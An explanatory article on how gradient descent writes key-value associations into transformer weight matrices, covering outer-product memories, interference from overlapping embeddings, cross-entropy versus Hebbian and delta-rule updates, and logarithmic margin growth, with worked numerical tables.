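# How gradient descent stores associations in transformer weight matrices

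## Weight matrices as stores of key-value pairs

A transformer is the kind of neural network behind most large language models. It receives text as a sequence of tokens (words or fragments of words) and estimates which token comes next. It stores what it has learned in its weight matrices, large tables of numbers that multiply the vectors passing through the network. Training sets these numbers by gradient descent, an algorithm that computes how a small change in each number would affect the prediction error, shifts every number slightly in the direction that lowers the error, and repeats this on the next batch of text.

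After enough of these shifts, a model that reads "The Space Needle is located in the city of" continues with "Seattle". The fact is stored somewhere in the matrices, in numbers that also store many other facts. A line of theory from around 2023 explains how this can work by treating a weight matrix as an associative memory, a store in which one vector (the key) retrieves another (the value). The theory starts with a model small enough that one can write down exactly what each training step does to it.

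### The one-matrix model

*Learning Associative Memories with Gradient Descent* (Cabannes, Şimşek and Bietti, 2024) studies a single matrix in isolation. The N possible inputs and M possible outputs are all tokens, and each input x has exactly one correct output, f*(x). An association is an input paired with its correct output. Some inputs appear more often than others, and p(x) is the frequency of x in the training data.

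Matrices act on vectors, so every token needs one: a list of d numbers, where d is the embedding dimension. The embedding e_x stands for x on the way in and serves as the key. The unembedding u_y stands for the answer y on the way out and serves as the value. Between them is a d-by-d matrix W, the only thing that training changes. To answer x, the model multiplies the key by W and takes the inner product of the result with every value in turn. That gives each candidate answer a score, also called a logit:

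score of y for x = u_y^T W e_x

(The T turns a column of numbers into a row, so the whole expression is one number.) The model's answer is whichever y scores highest. When that y is f*(x), the model recalls the association.

Gradient descent needs a smoother measure of success than right or wrong. The softmax function supplies one by turning scores into probabilities. It exponentiates each score and divides by the total:

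p_W(y | x) = exp(u_y^T W e_x) / Σ_z exp(u_z^T W e_x)

The cross-entropy loss on an input x is −log p_W(f*(x) | x). It is near zero when the model gives the correct answer f*(x) a probability near one, and it grows without limit as that probability approaches zero. The overall loss L(W) averages this loss over inputs, weighted by their frequency p(x).

Adding the same amount to all the scores leaves the softmax unchanged, so only differences between scores matter. The margin is the correct answer's score minus a wrong answer's score, using the highest-scoring wrong answer unless another is specified. The model recalls an association when its margin is positive. If there are just two possible answers, the loss at margin m is log(1 + e^(−m)), which is 0.69 at m = 0, 0.31 at m = 1 and 0.007 at m = 5. The loss is never exactly zero, so gradient descent keeps increasing the margins long after the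 model answers everything correctly. Much of the theory concerns this later period.

### Storing three pairs and reading one back

A matrix can store a pair of vectors, a key e and a value u, as their outer product u e^T. This is a d-by-d matrix whose entry in row i and column j is the i-th number of u times the j-th number of e. Multiplying it by any vector v gives u (e^T v), which is u scaled by the inner product of e and v. The result is u if v equals e and e has length one, and zero if v is at right angles to e. A sum of outer products can store several pairs in the same matrix.

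Take three associations: France with Paris, Japan with Tokyo, Kenya with Nairobi. Suppose the three keys have length one and are at right angles to each other, and the three values likewise (such vectors are orthonormal). The matrix is

W = u_Paris e_France^T + u_Tokyo e_Japan^T + u_Nairobi e_Kenya^T

Multiplying W by e_Japan removes the first and third terms and leaves u_Tokyo. Tokyo scores 1 and the other two score 0, so the margin is 1. Recall is perfect, though the softmax gives Tokyo a probability of only 0.58. Making W five times larger raises that to 0.99 without changing any answer.

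Now suppose each pair of keys has an inner product, or key overlap, of 0.2 instead of 0. Looking up Japan now also gives Paris and Nairobi scores of 0.2 each, because e_Japan lies partly along the other two keys. The change that writing one association makes to another's scores is called interference. Here it does little harm, since Tokyo still scores highest by 0.8. But interference grows with the strength of the association causing it. If the matrix holds the French pair six times as strongly as the others, looking up Japan gives Paris a score of 6 × 0.2 = 1.2, which exceeds Tokyo's score of 1, so the answer is wrong.

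| Looking up Japan | Paris | Tokyo | Nairobi | Margin | Probability of Tokyo |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Orthonormal keys | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.58 |
| Key overlap 0.2 | 0.2 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.53 |
| Key overlap 0.2, France six times as strong | 1.2 | 1 | 0.2 | −0.2 | 0.37 |

Errors can also occur when all the pairs are equally strong. *Scaling Laws for Associative Memories* (Cabannes, Dohmatob and Bietti, 2023) illustrates this with three such pairs, in which some of the values overlap as well as the inputs. The third pair's value lies close to the second's, so when the first input leaks into both, the leaks add up in favour of the second answer and outweigh the correct one.

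In general, W is a weighted sum of outer products u_y e_x^T. Any part of W that such a sum can't express has no effect on the scores. If the vectors are orthonormal, the weight on u_y e_x^T is the score of y for x, so the matrix is a lookup table in different coordinates. Gradient descent also produces sums of this form on its own.

The scheme is half a century older than the transformer. Willshaw, Buneman and Longuet-Higgins published an associative memory of this family in 1969, and Kohonen's correlation-matrix memory followed in 1972. *Key-value memory in the brain* (Gershman, Fiete and Irie, 2025) describes Kohonen's memory as a matrix that starts at zero, adds the outer product of key and value for each new pair, and returns a value when multiplied by a cue.

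### Why random vectors barely overlap

A space of d dimensions has room for only d vectors at right angles to each other. Vocabularies often have around 50,000 tokens, while d is a few hundred or a few thousand, so the vectors for a full vocabulary can't all be exactly orthogonal, but they can easily be nearly orthogonal.

Two random vectors with d coordinates, each drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean zero and variance 1/d, have length close to 1. Their inner product is a sum of d terms, each of typical size 1/d and equally likely to be positive or negative. Because the signs are random, the terms mostly cancel, and the typical overlap between the vectors is only √d × 1/d = 1/√d. *Birth of a Transformer* (Bietti, Cabannes and colleagues, 2023) builds its account of transformer memory on this fact. The typical overlap is about 0.09 for d = 128, the size used in most of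 the paper's experiments, and about 0.03 for d = 1,024, an angle of about 88 degrees. Some pairs overlap more, but among the 1.25 billion pairs formed by 50,000 random vectors in 1,024 dimensions, the largest overlap would be about 0.2.

Similarly, multiplying an embedding by a random matrix gives a vector of roughly the same length that is nearly orthogonal to the original and to all the other embeddings. Bietti and colleagues call this a remapping. In a network with several layers, it allows two versions of one token to be carried, such as "this token is here" and "this token came just before", while keeping them distinct.

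Unlike random embeddings, trained embeddings tend to be similar for words with related meanings. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, also found that in models with large d the embeddings and unembeddings were concentrated in a fairly small fraction of the available dimensions. The figure of 1/√d is the overlap expected from chance alone, not a measurement of any language model, and overlaps between related words may well be much larger.

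### Which matrices in a transformer work this way

A transformer keeps one vector for each position in the text. The vector begins as the token's embedding, usually plus a second vector that encodes the position, and each layer adds its output to the vector. Each layer is either an attention layer, which moves information between positions, or a feed-forward layer, which works on each position separately.

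An attention layer contains one or more heads, each with four matrices: W_Q (query), W_K (key), W_V (value) and W_O (output). Let x_t be the vector at the current position t and x_s the vector at a position s no later than t. The head computes an attention score for each s, x_s^T W_K^T W_Q x_t. A softmax over positions turns these scores into weights that sum to one. The head then averages the vectors x_s with those weights, multiplies the average by W_O W_V, and adds the result to x_t.

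The four matrices enter this calculation only as two products, and Elhage and colleagues point out that these do separate jobs. The key-query product W_K^T W_Q determines which positions the head copies from. Its score has the same form as u_y^T W e_x, so the product can be read as a store of pairs of the form "when the current vector is a, favour positions that hold b". A head that pairs every position with the one before it will always copy from the previous token. The output-value product W_O W_V determines what the copied vector turns into. It can store pairs that map a token in the text to the answer that token should support. Induction heads, which continue a repeated pattern in a text, combine stored mappings of both types.

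In attention, "key" and "value" refer to the vectors W_K x_s and W_V x_s. Here, "key" means the vector e_x used to look up a stored association, unless we write "attention key".

The feed-forward layers hold about two-thirds of a standard transformer's parameters. Each has two matrices with a nonlinear function between them. In *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020) treated the rows of the first matrix as keys and the rows of the second as values, so that each hidden unit is one memory cell. They sampled 160 keys from a 16-layer model and showed annotators the 25 training passages that activated each key most. The annotators found at least one recognisable pattern for every key, such as passages ending in a range of times. The evidence that values store matching predictions is weaker. In the upper layers, a value's top-ranked token matched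 the next word of the passage that most activated its key up to 3.5% of the time, compared with 0.0004% expected by chance. In at least 68% of cases, a layer's overall prediction differed from the prediction of every cell in it, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that each cell stores one fact.

In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022), Meng, Bau and colleagues proposed a reading closer to the one-matrix model, in which the second feed-forward matrix alone is the associative memory and the whole pattern of hidden activity is the key. In GPT-2 XL (1.5 billion parameters), they scrambled the name of a subject and then restored the model's internal states one at a time to see which brought back the right answer. Restoring feed-forward outputs at the last token of the name recovered up to 6.6 percentage points of probability on average, against 1.6 for attention. They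 then added a single outer product to one of these feed-forward matrices to install a new answer. Across 10,000 test facts, the edited model gave the new answer 99.8% of the time. Ordinary fine-tuning of one layer reached 99.6%, so the success rate is not evidence of where the model originally stored the fact. The edit does show that one outer product is enough to make a real transformer matrix return a chosen value. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) applies the same reading to language models that fill in masked tokens.

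All of these stores are in the weights, which are set during training and stay the same whatever text the model is reading. Attention also performs a lookup over the current text. It computes attention keys and values from the tokens present and compares the keys with a query, and these keys and values are discarded when the text is gone. Gershman and colleagues show that attention without its softmax is mathematically a correlation-matrix memory filled afresh from each input. Gradient descent does not write this temporary memory directly, but it does write the matrices that determine how the memory works. The weights can store the fact that Tokyo is the capital of Japan, whereas the name of a character introduced two paragraphs ago has to come from the context.

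### What the model leaves out

Researchers study a single matrix because it is easier to analyze. *How Do Transformers Learn to Associate Tokens* (2026) studies fuller transformers and approximates their weights by leading terms, because the exact form of even one weight matrix after a given number of training steps is hard to derive. With one matrix and fixed vectors, the loss is convex, so training cannot get stuck in a local minimum that is worse than the global one. The simplified model is still producing results, such as the precise formula in *Factual recall in linear associative memories* (2026) for how many associations it can hold. However, its assumptions leave out several features of real networks.

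The embeddings stay fixed, although real training adjusts them too. *Understanding Factual Recall in Transformers via Associative Memories* (Nichani, Lee and Bietti, 2024) defends this choice. It argues that the whole network shares the embeddings, so a single matrix deep inside it that handles one subtask cannot adapt them to that subtask. This seems reasonable for a snapshot of training, but less so over a long run, in which the overlaps between embeddings would drift.

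The model also has a single matrix where attention has products of two, and training a product behaves differently from training a single matrix. It omits the normalisation steps and nonlinear functions between real layers. Its input is a single clean embedding, while a matrix inside a transformer receives a sum of several. Because W is linear, it acts on each part of the sum separately, and a part for which it stores nothing need not affect the output. But as Bietti and colleagues note, linearity also means that the output for two tokens together is always the sum of the outputs for each. If some combination of subject and relation needs a different output, a nonlinear feed-forward layer can produce it but a linear store cannot.

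Finally, each input has one correct answer. "Barack" followed by "Obama" comes close to that, but most words have many plausible successors. If the data contain several answers for an input, the model minimizes its loss by reproducing their frequencies, which requires only finite scores. Bietti and colleagues construct a matrix that does this by weighting each u_y e_x^T by the logarithm of the frequency with which y follows x. When each input has only one answer and the matrix can recall every association, a larger margin always lowers the loss further, so no finite matrix minimizes it.

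## What one gradient step writes into the matrix

A gradient descent step replaces W with W − η∇L(W). The gradient ∇L(W) has the same shape as W and contains the derivative of the loss with respect to each entry, and the learning rate η sets the step size. For the cross-entropy loss, the gradient is a sum of outer products of values and keys, so each step adds the same kind of terms to W that make up an associative memory.

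### Deriving the update

Take one input x and write s_y for u_y^T W e_x, the score of answer y. The cross-entropy loss on x is then a sum of two terms:

loss on x = −s_correct + log Σ_z exp(s_z)

Raising the score s_y by a small amount raises the second term by p_W(y | x) times that amount. If y is the correct answer, the first term also falls by the full amount. The slope of the loss with respect to s_y is therefore p_W(y | x) − 1 for the correct answer and p_W(y | x) for every other answer.

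The score depends linearly on W. Its slope with respect to the entry in row i and column j is the i-th number of u_y times the j-th number of e_x, and these products are the entries of u_y e_x^T. Multiplying the two slopes and adding over all answers gives

gradient on x = (ū_x − u_correct) e_x^T, where ū_x = Σ_y p_W(y | x) u_y

The vector ū_x is the model's average predicted value: the average of all the answers' values, weighted by the probability the model gives each one. Averaging over inputs and stepping against the gradient gives the full update:

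W ← W + η Σ_x p(x) (u_correct − ū_x) e_x^T

Bietti and colleagues prove a slightly more general version, in which one input can have several answers. If y follows x with frequency p(y | x) in the data, the step adds η p(x) (p(y | x) − p_W(y | x)) u_y e_x^T for each y. This term is zero once the model's probabilities match the data. They also point out that, because every step adds only terms of the form u_y e_x^T, the matrix always equals a multiple of its initial value plus a weighted sum of such terms. Weight decay, which shrinks W a little at each step, changes the coefficients but not the form.

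Each input's contribution, or write, is a product of its frequency, an error vector and its key.

The frequency p(x) scales the whole write. In practice, each step uses a random batch of examples, and the input's share of the batch replaces p(x). A pair missing from the batch gets no write. With a batch of 32, a pair with frequency 0.05 is missing about one time in five.

The error vector u_correct − ū_x determines which answers the step strengthens and which it weakens. Its coefficients are 1 − p_W for the correct answer and −p_W for each wrong one, and they add up to zero. The step most weakens the wrong answers with the highest current probabilities. The orthonormal store of three capitals gave Tokyo a probability of 0.58 for Japan, so the next write for Japan would add 0.42 u_Tokyo and subtract 0.21 u_Paris and 0.21 u_Nairobi (all times η and the frequency). With that matrix multiplied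 by five, Tokyo had a probability of 0.99, and the coefficient on u_Tokyo would be only 0.013. This shrinking of the gradient as the correct answer's probability approaches 1 is called saturation.

The key e_x determines which inputs the write affects. The scores of another input x′ change by the same amount as those of x, multiplied by the key overlap e_x^T e_x′. This interference can damage old facts when new ones are stored.

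### A first step from an empty matrix

Suppose that W starts at zero and has to store four associations, A to D, with frequencies 0.6, 0.25, 0.1 and 0.05. The four keys are orthonormal, and so are the four values. At the start every score is zero, so the model gives each answer a probability of 1/4. The error coefficients are then 3/4 for the correct answer and −1/4 for each wrong one, whichever input the model is looking up. After one step, the correct answer's score is 0.75 η p(x), each wrong answer's score is −0.25 η p(x), and the margin is η p(x). With η = 1:

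| Association | Frequency | Correct score | Each wrong score | Margin | Probability of correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 0.4500 | −0.1500 | 0.60 | 0.38 |
| B | 0.25 | 0.1875 | −0.0625 | 0.25 | 0.30 |
| C | 0.10 | 0.0750 | −0.0250 | 0.10 | 0.27 |
| D | 0.05 | 0.0375 | −0.0125 | 0.05 | 0.26 |

All four margins are positive, so the model recalls every association after a single step, as it would with any positive learning rate. But A is twelve times as strong as D, and the probability of the correct output for D is barely higher than it was before training. The average loss has only fallen from 1.39 to 1.08.

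The weakest associations are also the easiest to lose. If the keys for A and D overlapped by more than 1/12, the model would answer D's input with A's output. With many inputs of very unequal frequency, the model recalls only some pairs correctly after the first step. A random starting matrix has a similar effect. If its entries have variance 1/d, it contributes about 1/√d to each score, or 0.03 for d = 1,024, which is small compared with A's margin of 0.6 but more than half of D's margin of 0.05.

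### Hebbian writes, the delta rule and cross-entropy

Kohonen's memory used a simpler rule, the Hebbian write, which adds η u e^T whenever the pair appears, regardless of what the matrix already holds. It is named after the psychologist Donald Hebb, who proposed in 1949 that connections strengthen between neurons that are active together. The delta rule, which Widrow and Hoff published in 1960, first looks up the key and then writes only the difference between u and the result, adding η (u − W e) e^T.

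Both rules are also gradient steps, but on different losses. *Fast weight programming and linear transformers* (Irie and Gershman, 2025) gives the loss for each. The delta rule descends the squared error ½‖u − W e‖². The Hebbian write descends −u^T W e, the negative of the correct answer's score, which is also the first term of the cross-entropy loss. On its own, this term has no minimum, because a larger matrix can always lower it further. The second term, the logarithm of the total, supplies the correction −ū_x. A cross-entropy step is therefore a Hebbian write of the correct value minus a Hebbian write of the value the model currently expects. *Hebbian-Descent* (2019) similarly splits the squared-error step into a Hebbian step towards the desired output minus another based on the network's current output.

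To see how the rules differ, take a matrix that starts at zero, with four orthonormal values, and write the same pair repeatedly with η = 0.5:

| Rule | Added at each step | Margin after 1 step | After 2 steps | After 10 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hebbian | η u e^T | 0.50 | 1.00 | 5.00 |
| Delta rule | η (u − W e) e^T | 0.50 | 0.75 | 1.00 |
| Cross-entropy | η (u − ū_x) e^T | 0.50 | 0.93 | 2.67 |

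The first step gives the same margin under all three rules. At W = 0, the delta rule subtracts nothing, and cross-entropy subtracts the same amount from every score, which doesn't change the margins. From the second step on, the margins differ. The Hebbian margin grows by 0.5 every step. The delta rule's margin converges to 1 because its target is an exact output vector, and the rule would weaken a pair that had overshot that target. Cross-entropy has no such target, so its margin keeps growing, but by ever smaller amounts.

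The error term matters more when the correct answer changes. Suppose the matrix returns Kyoto for Japan with a score of 1, but the correct answer in the training data is now Tokyo. One Hebbian write with η = 1 leaves both cities tied at 1. The delta rule lowers Kyoto to 0 and raises Tokyo to 1. If Paris is the only other possible answer, a cross-entropy step raises Tokyo to 0.79 but only lowers Kyoto to 0.42.

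Models that write to a memory matrix while they read a text provide some evidence that error correction helps. Irie and Gershman report that versions using the delta rule consistently outperformed purely additive ones in language modelling and other tasks. *Activation-Keyed Momentum* (2026) notes that a purely Hebbian sum accumulates interference, whereas the delta rule removes the old association at a key before it writes the new one. These memories are temporary, unlike trained weights, but the algebra of the writes is the same.

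Deeper in a network, the gradient of any linear layer on one example is still an outer product. The layer's input is the key, and an error vector replaces ū_x − u_correct. Backpropagation (the procedure that computes gradients layer by layer) carries this error back from the output through the later layers. *Nested Learning* (Behrouz, Razaviyayn and colleagues, 2025) describes training such a layer as storing a map from each input to the error in its prediction. The paper distinguishes this from a Hebbian write, because a Hebbian rule takes its values as given, while here the current weights help produce the error. The value written for the same example therefore changes as training proceeds, and in a deep layer it also changes when later layers do.

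Many optimizers also use momentum, which means they update the weights with a running average of recent gradients instead of the latest one. *Activation-Keyed Momentum* treats this average as a second associative memory, filled with recent keys and errors. Behrouz and colleagues calculate that, with the common decay factor of 0.9, about 99% of the average comes from the last 40-odd gradients. Each write is therefore spread over dozens of steps, and part of it reflects errors that the model may already have corrected.

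### Inputs that are sums of several vectors

The derivation never used the fact that e_x is the embedding of a single token. Any vector h can take its place, including the sums that matrices inside a transformer receive. For such inputs it helps to group the update by answer instead of by input. Bietti and colleagues do this in a second lemma. A step on examples (h, y) gives

W ← W + η Σ_y p(y) u_y (μ_y − μ̂_y)^T

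where p(y) is the frequency of answer y and μ_y is its class-conditional mean, the average of h over the examples whose correct answer is y. The other average, μ̂_y, runs over all examples and weights each h by the probability p_W(y | h) that the model gives to y, divided by p(y). The key that the step writes for y is therefore the typical input that goes with y, minus the typical input for which the model predicts y. Anything that contributes equally to both averages cancels.

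Their example is a token plus an irrelevant position. The input is h = e_x + q_t, where x is one of N equally frequent tokens, each with its own answer, and q_t is a vector for a random position t. The answer depends only on the token. Starting from W = 0:

1. The average input for the answer to x is μ_y = e_x + q̄, where q̄ is the average position vector.
2. The model gives every answer the same probability, so μ̂_y is the average of all inputs, ē + q̄, where ē is the average token embedding.
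3. The difference is e_x − ē, and the position has dropped out.

The matrix after one step is (η/N) Σ_x u_correct (e_x − ē)^T. If the vectors are nearly orthonormal, the correct answer scores about η/N higher than every other answer at every position. The step stores the token as the key and omits the position, although every input contained both.

This relies on averaging over infinitely many examples, and Bietti and colleagues leave the finite case open. Suppose, for example, that all the vectors are orthonormal and each token appears in the training data exactly once, at some position. Then μ_y contains that position vector at full strength, and the gradient step writes it as strongly as the token's vector. If the token later appears at a new position, its correct answer scores the same as the answer of every token trained at that position. If each token instead appears at n different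 positions in training, each position vector is written only 1/n as strongly as the token's, and the margin rises to 1 − 1/n of its ideal size.

More data does not keep position out of the key if position really correlates with the answer. If one answer tends to come at the start of a text, its average input contains more of the early position vectors than the overall average does, and the step writes them into the key. The gradient filters out only what is uncorrelated with the answer in the training data, so it keeps accidental correlations along with useful cues.

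### Limited data and overlapping embeddings

*Learning to Recall with Transformers Beyond Orthogonal Embeddings* (Vural, Bietti and colleagues, 2026) analyses a harder version of this problem, with a finite training set and random embeddings that overlap. Each of the n training sequences contains L tokens, drawn at random from a vocabulary of N. One token is marked with an extra "trigger" vector, and the answer depends only on that token. The model has an attention layer, which must learn to pick out the marked token, and a matrix W, which must learn the N associations. Both start at zero. Training takes three gradient steps, first on W, then on the attention weights, and then on W again.

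During the first step, attention is spread evenly, so W receives the average of all L tokens, and the marked token makes up only 1/L of it. With infinite data the distractors would cancel, because on average they are the same for every answer. With n sequences they don't cancel completely, and the write splits into three parts:

- the N correct associations, each with a strength of about η/(NL)
- a bias, which arises because the average token embedding is not zero
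- random noise from the distractors, with a typical size of η/√(NLn), measured by the most it can stretch a vector

The analysis covers training sets where n is well below N × L, and in these the noise is larger than the correct part. With N = 10,000 tokens, sequences of length L = 100 and n = 100,000 training sequences, the noise is about three times as large.

Training can still succeed because of the second step, whose gradient averages over all n sequences. The trigger vector is the same in every sequence, so its contributions add up, while those of the distractors largely cancel. Once attention selects the marked token, the last step can write the associations from nearly clean inputs.

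Whether this works depends on the embedding dimension d. Ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, d² must be at least N for the matrix to have room for the associations, and at least N^(2/3) L^(8/3) / n^(4/3) for the signal to outweigh the bias. When the second condition is stricter, the required number of sequences, n, scales as d^(−3/2), so halving d requires about 2.8 times as much data. A smaller matrix can work in principle, but gradient descent needs more examples to find the associations because the embeddings overlap more.

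Vural and colleagues ran the three steps for a range of vocabulary sizes, with L proportional to N. When n grew as N log N, the required d² grew as N^2.02, and the theory predicts an exponent of 2. When n grew as N^1.5, the required d² grew as N^1.42, against a prediction of about 1.3. But they fitted these curves at accuracies of only 10% to 15%, while the theorem is about accuracy close to 100%, so the runs are better evidence for the scaling than for successful recall.

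Longer training reduces the problem. With Adam, an optimizer that adapts the step size for each parameter, the required dimension after the first pass through the data was close to the theory's prediction. After 16 passes, it was nearly as small as the matrix's capacity allows, even with n growing as N log N. More data and shorter sequences helped throughout, but the exponents changed with the number of steps and the batch size. Vural and colleagues also prove a lower bound on the data needed by any method that works from noisy versions of the untrained attention layer's outputs. This bound also rises as d shrinks, but it is below what the three-step procedure needs, so it is still unknown how much of the extra data is unavoidable.

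### The first steps of whole transformers

Training a transformer on natural text updates all its matrices at once. *How Do Transformers Learn to Associate Tokens* derives what the early gradient steps write into the matrices in this setting. Its model has several attention layers but no feed-forward layers, and every token has its own coordinate, so the keys are exactly orthogonal.

Starting from zero, the first step changes only the output matrix, the one that turns the final vectors into scores. The gradient of each value matrix contains the output matrix as a factor, and the gradient of the attention weights contains both, so all of these gradients are zero at first. The output matrix's entry for token x followed by token y becomes

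η p(x) (p(y | x) − 1/M)

This is the update that Bietti and colleagues' first lemma gives at W = 0. For association A in the four-pair example, it gives the same 0.45 and −0.15. The value matrices begin to change at the second step and the attention weights at the third. After s steps, the main terms have grown roughly as sη in the output matrix, (sη)² in the value matrices and (sη)⁴ in the attention matrices.

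These main terms, which the authors call leading terms, combine three tables of statistics from the training text:

- The **bigram mapping** is the table just given, which records which token follows which. In TinyStories, a dataset of simple children's stories, it links "red" to "ball", "balloon" and "truck".
- The **interchangeability mapping** links tokens that tend to follow the same words, such as "happy" with "sad" and "excited". It is the bigram table multiplied by its own transpose.
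- The **context mapping** records which tokens tend to appear anywhere earlier in the text, and links "fish" to "pond", "lake" and "water".

The value matrices combine the context and bigram mappings, and the attention weights combine all three mappings. So even the early updates to the attention layers contain more than pairs of neighbouring words.

A test of the formulas used a three-layer model trained on TinyStories with a vocabulary of 3,000 words. It measured the cosine similarity between the model's weights and the predicted ones, which is 1 when two matrices are proportional. At a learning rate of 0.005, the similarity stayed above 0.998 for 100 passes through the data, or about 3,200 steps. The theorem's conditions cover only about five steps at these settings. At ten times that learning rate, the similarity was at least 0.9 after 30 passes and above 0.7 after 100.

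But the model was still weak at that point. Its loss had fallen from 8.00, the result of guessing evenly among all 3,000 words, to 5.35, equivalent to guessing evenly among about 210. The agreement therefore provides little evidence about a fully trained model.

Removing the predicted component from one matrix at a time shows how much the model relied on it. Removing it from the output matrix raised the loss from 5.35 to 8.29, slightly worse than guessing uniformly. Removing it from a single value matrix raised the loss to between 6.19 and 6.53. Removing it from the attention weights never raised the loss above 5.36. The formula predicts the direction of the attention weights well, but at this stage those weights hardly affect the model's predictions.

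Pythia-1.4B, a language model with published checkpoints from throughout its training, is a more realistic but less direct test. It has feed-forward layers and several attention heads per layer, so its weights can't be compared with the formulas entry by entry. The test instead compares which tokens the model treats as similar with the similarities that the leading terms predict from 100,000 web texts. Early in training, the two matched closely in almost every layer, with the first layer's attention weights as the main exception. Later, the model gradually moved away from these statistics, beginning in its earlier layers.

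## How an association strengthens over many steps

After one step from an empty matrix, every margin is positive but small. The later steps are easiest to calculate when the keys are orthogonal, because a write for one input then doesn't change any other input's scores. Training the matrix is therefore equivalent to training N separate models, one per association.

### Two possible answers

Suppose input x has a correct answer, 1, and a single wrong answer, 2. Its margin is m = (u_1 − u_2)^T W e_x, and the softmax gives the wrong answer a probability of 1/(1 + e^m). The error vector u_correct − ū_x then simplifies to (u_1 − u_2)/(1 + e^m). Multiplying the gradient descent update by u_1 − u_2 on the left and e_x on the right gives the effect on the margin:

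change in m = η c / (1 + e^m), where c = p(x) |e_x|² |u_1 − u_2|²

The constant c combines the frequency of the pair, the squared length of its key and the squared distance between the two values, none of which change during training. But the denominator grows with the margin, so each step adds less than the one before, which is the simplest form of saturation.

As the steps become very small, gradient descent approaches gradient flow, in which the matrix changes continuously and time t is the number of steps multiplied by η. The margin then obeys

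(1 + e^m) dm = c dt

Integrating from m = 0 at t = 0 gives

m + e^m = 1 + ct

Cabannes and colleagues derive this equation and solve it for m using the product logarithm, the inverse of the function z e^z. The time needed to reach a given margin m is t = (m + e^m − 1)/c.

### From linear to logarithmic growth

If keys have length one and values are orthonormal, then |u_1 − u_2|² = 2 and c = 2p(x). While the margin m is close to zero, 1 + e^m is about 2 and m grows at a steady rate of p(x). Once e^m is much larger than m, the solution is close to m = log(ct). Doubling the training time doubles the margin in the first phase, but adds only log 2, or 0.69, in the second. The transition is gradual and happens at margins of around 1 to 2.

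| Margin | Loss on the pair | Time at frequency 0.1 | Time at frequency 0.01 | Time at frequency 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.31 | 14 | 136 | 1,359 |
| 2 | 0.13 | 42 | 419 | 4,195 |
| 3 | 0.049 | 110 | 1,104 | 11,043 |
| 5 | 0.0067 | 762 | 7,621 | 76,207 |
| 10 | 0.000045 | 110,000 | 1.1 million | 11 million |

At frequency 0.1, the margin initially grows by 0.1 per unit of time. Saturation slows this growth, so the margin takes 110 units to reach 3 and 110,000 units to reach 10. At the initial rate, it would take 30 and 100 units.

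Frequency enters the equation only by multiplying t, so a pair that is ten times rarer follows the same curve ten times more slowly. The effect on the margins themselves is milder. Late in training, two pairs with frequencies p_1 and p_2 have margins close to log(2p_1 t) and log(2p_2 t). Subtracting one from the other removes t and leaves log(p_1/p_2). For frequencies of 0.1 and 0.001, that is log 100, or 4.61:

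| Time | Margin at frequency 0.1 | Margin at frequency 0.001 | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.79 | 0.01 | 0.78 |
| 100 | 2.90 | 0.10 | 2.80 |
| 1,000 | 5.28 | 0.79 | 4.48 |
| 10,000 | 7.60 | 2.90 | 4.70 |
| 100,000 | 9.90 | 5.28 | 4.63 |
| 1,000,000 | 12.21 | 7.60 | 4.61 |

Cabannes and colleagues describe the rarer associations as catching up late in training. This is true of the ratio between the margins, which falls from 79 to 1.6 in this table. The difference between the margins never closes, but it matters less as both grow.

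### A bound on the loss

Real training takes steps of finite size, but the logarithm survives. Because e^z is at least 1 + z, each step raises e^m by at least ηc e^m/(1 + e^m), which is at least ηc/2 when the margin is not negative. If t now counts steps, starting from W = 0, this gives m ≥ log(1 + ηct/2). The loss on a pair, log(1 + e^(−m)), is always below e^(−m), so the average loss is at most

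L(W_t) ≤ (2/(ηt)) Σ_x p(x)/c_x

where c_x is the constant c for input x. With unit keys and orthonormal values, the right-hand side is N/(ηt). Cabannes and colleagues state the bound with half this constant, but their proof drops a factor of 1/2. For very small steps, the exact loss on a pair at margin 3 is 0.049, slightly more than the 0.045 that the published version would allow. The slip doesn't affect the order of the bound, 1/(ηt).

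The frequencies cancel out of N/(ηt) because the average weights each pair's loss by its frequency p(x). A rare pair has a higher loss once it saturates, about 1/(2p(x)ηt), but after weighting, every saturated pair contributes the same 1/(2ηt). *Heavy-Tailed Class Imbalance and Why Adam Outperforms Gradient Descent on Language Models* (2024) proves the same dependence on frequency for gradient flow with any number of answers, when each input has its own coordinate.

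### Many possible answers

With M orthonormal values, the margins against different wrong answers affect one another because all the answers share one softmax. Let s_y again be the score of answer y, and let A be the softmax denominator, Σ_z exp(s_z). For a unit key, gradient flow raises the correct score at the rate p(x)(1 − p_W(correct | x)) and lowers each wrong score s_y at the rate p(x) exp(s_y)/A.

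Cabannes and colleagues simplify this system by finding quantities that stay constant during training. One is the sum of all M scores, so the correct answer gains as much as the wrong answers lose in total. The others are the differences exp(−s_i) − exp(−s_j) between any two wrong answers i and j, which stay constant because exp(−s_y) grows at the same rate, p(x)/A, for every wrong answer y.

As a result, the wrong answers even out. Suppose two of them start with scores of 1 and 0, so that the conserved difference is 1 − 0.37 = 0.63. By the time the first has fallen to −3, the second must be at −3.03. Their order is the same as before, but the gap has almost gone. The highest-scoring wrong answer therefore stays the highest, and one equation describes the tightest margin throughout:

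(r + e^m) dm = p(x) (r + 1) dt

Here r is the sum of exp(s_y − s_top) over the wrong answers, where s_top is the highest wrong score. It is the effective number of competing wrong answers, close to 1 when one scores far above the others and equal to M − 1 when all are tied. Because r stays between these limits, the margin eventually grows like log t from any starting point.

If W starts at zero, the wrong answers are tied from the beginning, r is M − 1, and the equation integrates to

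(M − 1) m + e^m = 1 + M p(x) t

When M = 2, this is the earlier formula. In *Muon in Associative Memory Learning*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) derive the version for finite steps, in which each step adds η p(x) M/(e^m + M − 1) to the margin. For large M and a learning rate of 1, they find that the loss late in training is about 1/(p(x)t) on each pair and N/t in total.

Having more answers makes the linear phase longer, because growth slows only once e^m is comparable to M − 1 instead of 1. With 50,000 answers, the margin grows almost linearly until it is near log 50,000, or 10.8. At frequency 0.1, it reaches 3 after 30 time units, compared with 110 when there are two answers. But the correct answer's probability is then only 0.0004, because there are 49,999 alternatives. Raising that probability to 0.95 requires a margin of 13.8 and takes 328 time units, compared with a margin of 2.9 and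 105 time units for two answers. An association strengthens more slowly as the model becomes confident in the answer, and the margin at which that happens depends on the number of alternatives.

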